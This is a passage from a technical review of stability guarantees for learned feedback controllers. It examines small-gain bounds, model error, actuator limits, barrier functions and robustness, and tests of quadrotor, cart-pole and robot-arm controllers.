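A larger model error excludes more controllers. The controller $u=-kx$ with $0\le k<1.5$ corresponds to a $Q$ with Lipschitz constant $1.5k/(1.5-k)$, so one can compute which values of $k$ the theorem still permits:

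| Error in actuator strength, up to | Gain from $\tilde u$ to $\tilde y$ | Limit on the bound of $Q$ | Permitted $k$ up to | Stable $k$ up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 50 | 1.46 | 1.49 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 5 | 1.15 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The last column gives the true limit for the worst error of that size. The gap between the last two columns arises because the observer never uses the measurement. A different observer, $\hat x_{t+1}=0.5y_t+u_t$, uses it to correct the estimate fully at each step. With a 10% error, the gain from $\tilde u$ to $\tilde y$ falls to 0.1, and the theorem permits every $k$ up to the true limit of 1.36. However, this observer also lets more measurement noise into the estimate.

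For performance boosting, Furieri and colleagues prove that the loop stays stable if the gain of the learned operator $M$ satisfies

$$\gamma_M<\frac{1}{\gamma_\Delta(\gamma_F+1)} ,$$

where $\gamma_\Delta$ bounds the gain of the model's one-step prediction error and $\gamma_F$ is the gain of the real plant. For the plant with the stronger actuator, $\gamma_\Delta=0.1$ and $\gamma_F=2.2$, so the limit is about 3.1. A direct calculation permits 10, because here the error depends only on the control, whereas the formula also covers errors that depend on the state. As the model improves, the limit goes to infinity, unlike that of a small-gain test on the whole controller. Furieri and colleagues leave open how much model error worsens the best achievable performance.

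### Error bounds estimated from data

The small-gain theorem needs an upper bound on a gain. Zakwan and colleagues point out that finite simulations typically give only lower bounds, because an untested input may produce a larger response. Suppose the model error acts through the slow system

$$\tilde y_{t+1}=0.99\,\tilde y_t+0.002\,u_t ,$$

whose gain is again 0.2. In a test with a constant input, the innovation reaches only 0.079 times the input after 50 steps. A designer who takes 0.079 for the gain would permit bounds on $Q$ up to 12.7. But $\tilde u=12\tilde y$ makes the innovation grow by 1.4% per step, which a short test could miss too.

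Limiting $Q$ to 2.5 instead of 5 adds a safety margin that keeps the loop stable for gains up to 0.4. But working out how large the margin must be requires an assumption about the plant as well as data, such as a limit on how slowly the plant responds. A statistical bound on the error also has some probability of failing.

Even a gain computed from a model needs checking. In their robot example, Zakwan and colleagues compute a plant gain of 18.573 and keep the controller's gain just below 1/18.573. But their printed model adds each movement to the robot's current position, so one short push shifts the robot permanently. The output then has infinite energy, so the plant has no finite gain. A controller that always outputs zero meets their limit but would leave the robots where they started. The small-gain theorem can apply only after the designer adds a base controller that stabilizes the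 robots.

The guarantee is better supported in the cart-pole test of Barbara and colleagues because the simulated plant was linear and only the pole's mass was uncertain. They could compute the gain from $\tilde u$ to $\tilde y$ for different masses and tuned the base controller's observer to keep the loop stable over the whole range. A real cart also has friction, motor lag and nonlinear motion. Barbara and colleagues consider the gain critical and say that tight estimates of it are still needed for complex systems such as robots.

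### The base controller and the observer

Contraction and Lipschitz bounds, as the theorems use them, must hold for all states and signals. Barbara and colleagues say that their nonlinear test plant meets this condition under its base controller. Without noise, the equations are

$$\dot x_1=-x_1+x_3,\qquad \dot x_2=x_1^2-x_2-2x_1x_3+x_3,\qquad \dot x_3=-1.5x_3+\tilde u .$$

Under a constant $\tilde u$, $x_1$ and $x_3$ settle at $\tilde u/1.5$, and $x_2$ settles at $x_3-x_3^2$. Raising $\tilde u$ from 1.5 to 3 lowers the settled value of $x_2$ by 2, but raising it from 15 to 16.5 lowers that value by 20. The slope of $x_2$ against $\tilde u$ steepens without limit, so the plant has no global Lipschitz bound. The condition can hold only on a bounded region, and a complete proof would have to show that the signals stay in that region.

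For the observer, Barbara and colleagues prove the bound

$$|x_t-\hat x_t|\ \le\ \beta\alpha^t|x_0-\hat x_0|+\frac{\beta\sqrt{\gamma^2+1}}{1-\alpha}\,\max_{s<t}|d_s| ,$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the observer's contraction rate, overshoot and Lipschitz bound, and $d$ collects disturbances and measurement noise. With $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=5$, disturbances of at most 0.01 eventually cause an estimation error of at most 0.51. The bound holds for every $Q$, but one can't simply count model error as part of $d$, because the error may grow with the control. In the example with the stronger actuator and $q=100$, it grows without limit.

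### Actuator limits

No controller can stabilize the plant $x_{t+1}=1.2x_t+u_t$ from every starting state if $|u|$ cannot exceed 1. From $x=5$, the strongest correction, $u=-1$, only holds the state at 5, and from any larger value the state grows. A stability claim for an unstable plant with limited actuators must therefore specify the region of starting states where it holds.

Actuator limits are easier to handle when the plant is stable and the base controller is zero. The designer can then clip the output of $Q$ at the actuator's limit, because clipping never increases the distance between two signals and so preserves contraction and the Lipschitz bound. The observer must receive the clipped signal, since the difference between the commanded and delivered control would otherwise act as model error. If the plant needs a base controller, the limit also clips the stabilizing signal, and the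 proof no longer applies.

*Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (Pries and Ryll, 2025) tests a learned controller at these limits on a quadrotor. An acyclic REN uses the model's last prediction error and the upcoming path to compute a correction, which is added to a conventional position controller. The stability proof does not include the motor limits, although Pries and Ryll describe the guarantee as universal. With a 15 N external force, the combined controller crashed in 3% of simulated flights (one in 30), compared with 7% for the conventional controller alone and 27% for a predictive controller that solves an optimization problem at every step.

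Motor limits can make a path impossible to follow. The simulated quadrotor weighs 0.72 kg, and its rotors can produce at most 34 N of thrust. In another test it flew a circle with an acceleration of up to 40 m/s², which takes about 30 N. Where the 15 N force pushes outward, staying on the circle would take about 44 N, so no controller could have done it. The REN controller recovered from this disturbance with a smaller error than the other two controllers.

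### Sampling, delay and rounding

Suppose the command reaches the plant one step late and the model ignores the delay. In the scalar example with a correct actuator strength, the innovation becomes

$$\tilde y_{t+1}=0.5\,\tilde y_t+u_{t-1}-u_t+w_t .$$

If the model omits the delay, slow control signals nearly cancel, but a control signal that changes sign at every step passes with a gain of $2/1.5\approx1.33$. This lowers the limit on the bound of $Q$ to 0.75, which is stricter than the limit for a 50% error in actuator strength. If the model includes the delay, the control signal cancels again. A discrete-time guarantee covers only the sampling instants, so the machine can exceed a limit between two samples.

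Pries and Ryll chose an acyclic REN to keep the computing time fixed, since an iterative solver may need more steps for some inputs than for others. Their controller took 0.58 ms per command, compared with about 3 ms for the predictive controller. Their model included the motors' 30 ms lag. When the simulated motors were 30% slower than the model assumed, no flight crashed.

Rounding during operation is usually harmless in a contracting model. Single-precision arithmetic has a relative error of about $6\times10^{-8}$. In a model with one state near 1 and $\alpha=0.999$, such errors accumulate to at most about $6\times10^{-5}$. Rounding the stored weights can be more harmful. If weights are rounded to the nearest 1/64, a state weight of 0.999 becomes 1 and the model stops contracting. Developers who compress a network for a small processor therefore have to recheck the matrix inequality with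 the rounded weights. For general RENs, the solver's tolerance adds another error.

### Stability and constraint satisfaction

The machine can be unsafe even if every assumption about the loop holds. The earlier stable matrix with 0.5 and 2 in its first row doubles the length of the state $(0,1)$ before the state decays, which breaks a limit of 1.5 on that length. A stable loop can also settle at the wrong place. If a position sensor reads 0.1 too high, a controller that drives the reading to zero stops the machine 0.1 below its target. A wall doesn't affect the loop's equations until the machine hits it, so a stability proof cannot rule out a collision.

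Like Furieri and colleagues, Zakwan and colleagues relied on the cost function for collision avoidance. Their cost function penalizes pairs of robots that come closer than 0.185 m, and robots collide when they are less than 0.165 m apart. The four simulated robots reached their targets without colliding, but training used only 20 sampled starting conditions.

A barrier function turns a constraint into a condition on each control. It is a function $h$ that is nonnegative exactly on the allowed states, and the controller must ensure

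$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t),\qquad 0<\eta\le1 .$$

A state that starts in the allowed set then stays there. For $x_{t+1}=0.5x_t+u_t+w_t$ with $|w_t|\le0.1$ and the constraint $x\le1$, take $h=1-x$ and $\eta=1$. The condition becomes $u_t\le0.9-0.5x_t$. A filter can pass on the learned command if it is within this limit and replace it with the limit otherwise. The limit is 0.4 at the edge of the allowed set and 0.9 at $x=0$, so the filter allows larger commands inside the set than a fixed limit of 0.4 would.

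However, the filter reacts to the state, so it adds feedback that the proof for $Q$ does not cover, and the designer has to check stability again. The barrier must also account for actuator limits. A car that travels at 10 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so a barrier that depends only on its position reacts too late.

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the machine can reach and compares that set with the constraints. In the scalar example, let $|x_0|\le0.2$, $|u|\le0.3$ and $|w|\le0.1$. If $|x_t|\le r$, then $|x_{t+1}|\le0.5r+0.4$. Repeating this step raises the bound from 0.2 to 0.5, then 0.65, and so on, but never above 0.8. A Lipschitz bound makes such calculations easier for a neural network because it limits how far the outputs can spread.

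Barrier functions and reachability analysis also use the plant model, so they need a bound on the model's error. In the last example, a disturbance of up to 0.1 from unmodelled effects would raise the reachable limit from 0.8 to 1, leaving no margin.

### Lipschitz-bounded policies in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the function that maps observations to actions. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) trained policies with bounded Lipschitz constants on two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and playing the Atari game Pong. Policies with smaller bounds withstood disturbances, random noise and targeted attacks better than ordinary networks. Spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its norm, severely reduced performance when there were no perturbations, while sandwich layers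 improved robustness without this loss.

These results are empirical, because a Lipschitz bound on the controller does not make the loop stable, as the earlier example of $u=-2x$ showed. On an unstable plant, a small bound can even rule out stability. For $x_{t+1}=1.1x_t+u_t$, if the controller has a Lipschitz bound of 0.05 and outputs $u=0$ at $x=0$, any nonzero state grows in magnitude by at least 5% per step.

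A smaller bound doesn't always make the loop less sensitive either. If the observation is wrong by a constant $\epsilon$, the system settles $2\epsilon$ from the target under the policy $u=-0.2x$, but only $1.1\epsilon$ away under $u=-1.1x$. The policy with the smaller bound reacts less to the wrong observation, but it also corrects the resulting error less.

### Tests on hardware

The applied studies differ in how much of the argument they check:

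| Study | Test | Established | Taken on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbara and colleagues, cart and pole | Simulation | Gain from $\tilde u$ to $\tilde y$ in a linear model with uncertain pole mass | Absence of other model errors |
| Zakwan and colleagues, wheeled robots | Simulation | Gain of the controller | Finite gain of the plant, which the printed model contradicts |
| Pries and Ryll, quadrotor | Simulation and hardware | Contraction of the REN | Contraction under the base controller, sufficiently small model error |
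| *BoBDeLaN*, robot arm | Simulation and hardware | Contraction and Lipschitz bound of the encoder | Stability of the whole loop |

Pries and Ryll trained their controller only in simulation and then flew it on a real quadrotor along a racing path in strong wind. It deviated less from the path than the conventional and predictive controllers. The flight arena supplied accurate position measurements, so the test did not require an observer to work with poor sensors.

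Pries and Ryll also tested model error in simulation. When the quadrotor was 30% heavier than in the controller's model, their controller had an average position error of 0.62 m and no crashes, while the conventional controller had an error of 0.89 m and crashed in 7% of flights. But the simulator also included air drag, which the controller's model omitted, so the prediction error depended on the aircraft's own motion and therefore on past controls. Pries and Ryll note that $Q$ needs a suitable Lipschitz bound in this case, but give no value for the bound. The flights are good evidence that the controller is robust, but they do not confirm that the theorem's conditions held.

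*BoBDeLaN* proves the weaker result that small changes in the measurements cause only limited changes in the encoder's estimate of the payload's effect, and it states that this does not establish closed-loop stability. Extending the bound to the predicted torques also requires the sensitivity of the torque model, which the paper estimates as the largest value found in recorded robot data. It notes that untested states may give a larger value.

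In 600 simulated runs with new payloads of up to 4 kg, the bounded encoder again followed the path less closely than the LSTM. Its median position error was 45% of the error of a baseline controller without a learned model, compared with 28% for the LSTM. On the real arm, accelerations with the bounded encoder were about 1.4 times the baseline's, compared with 2.9 times for the LSTM. In simulations with payloads of 5 to 8 kg, the median position error was 33% for both encoders, but these tests used five times the normal torque limits. The optimization inside the controller still failed in three of 600 runs with each encoder, and bounding the encoder cannot prevent such failures.
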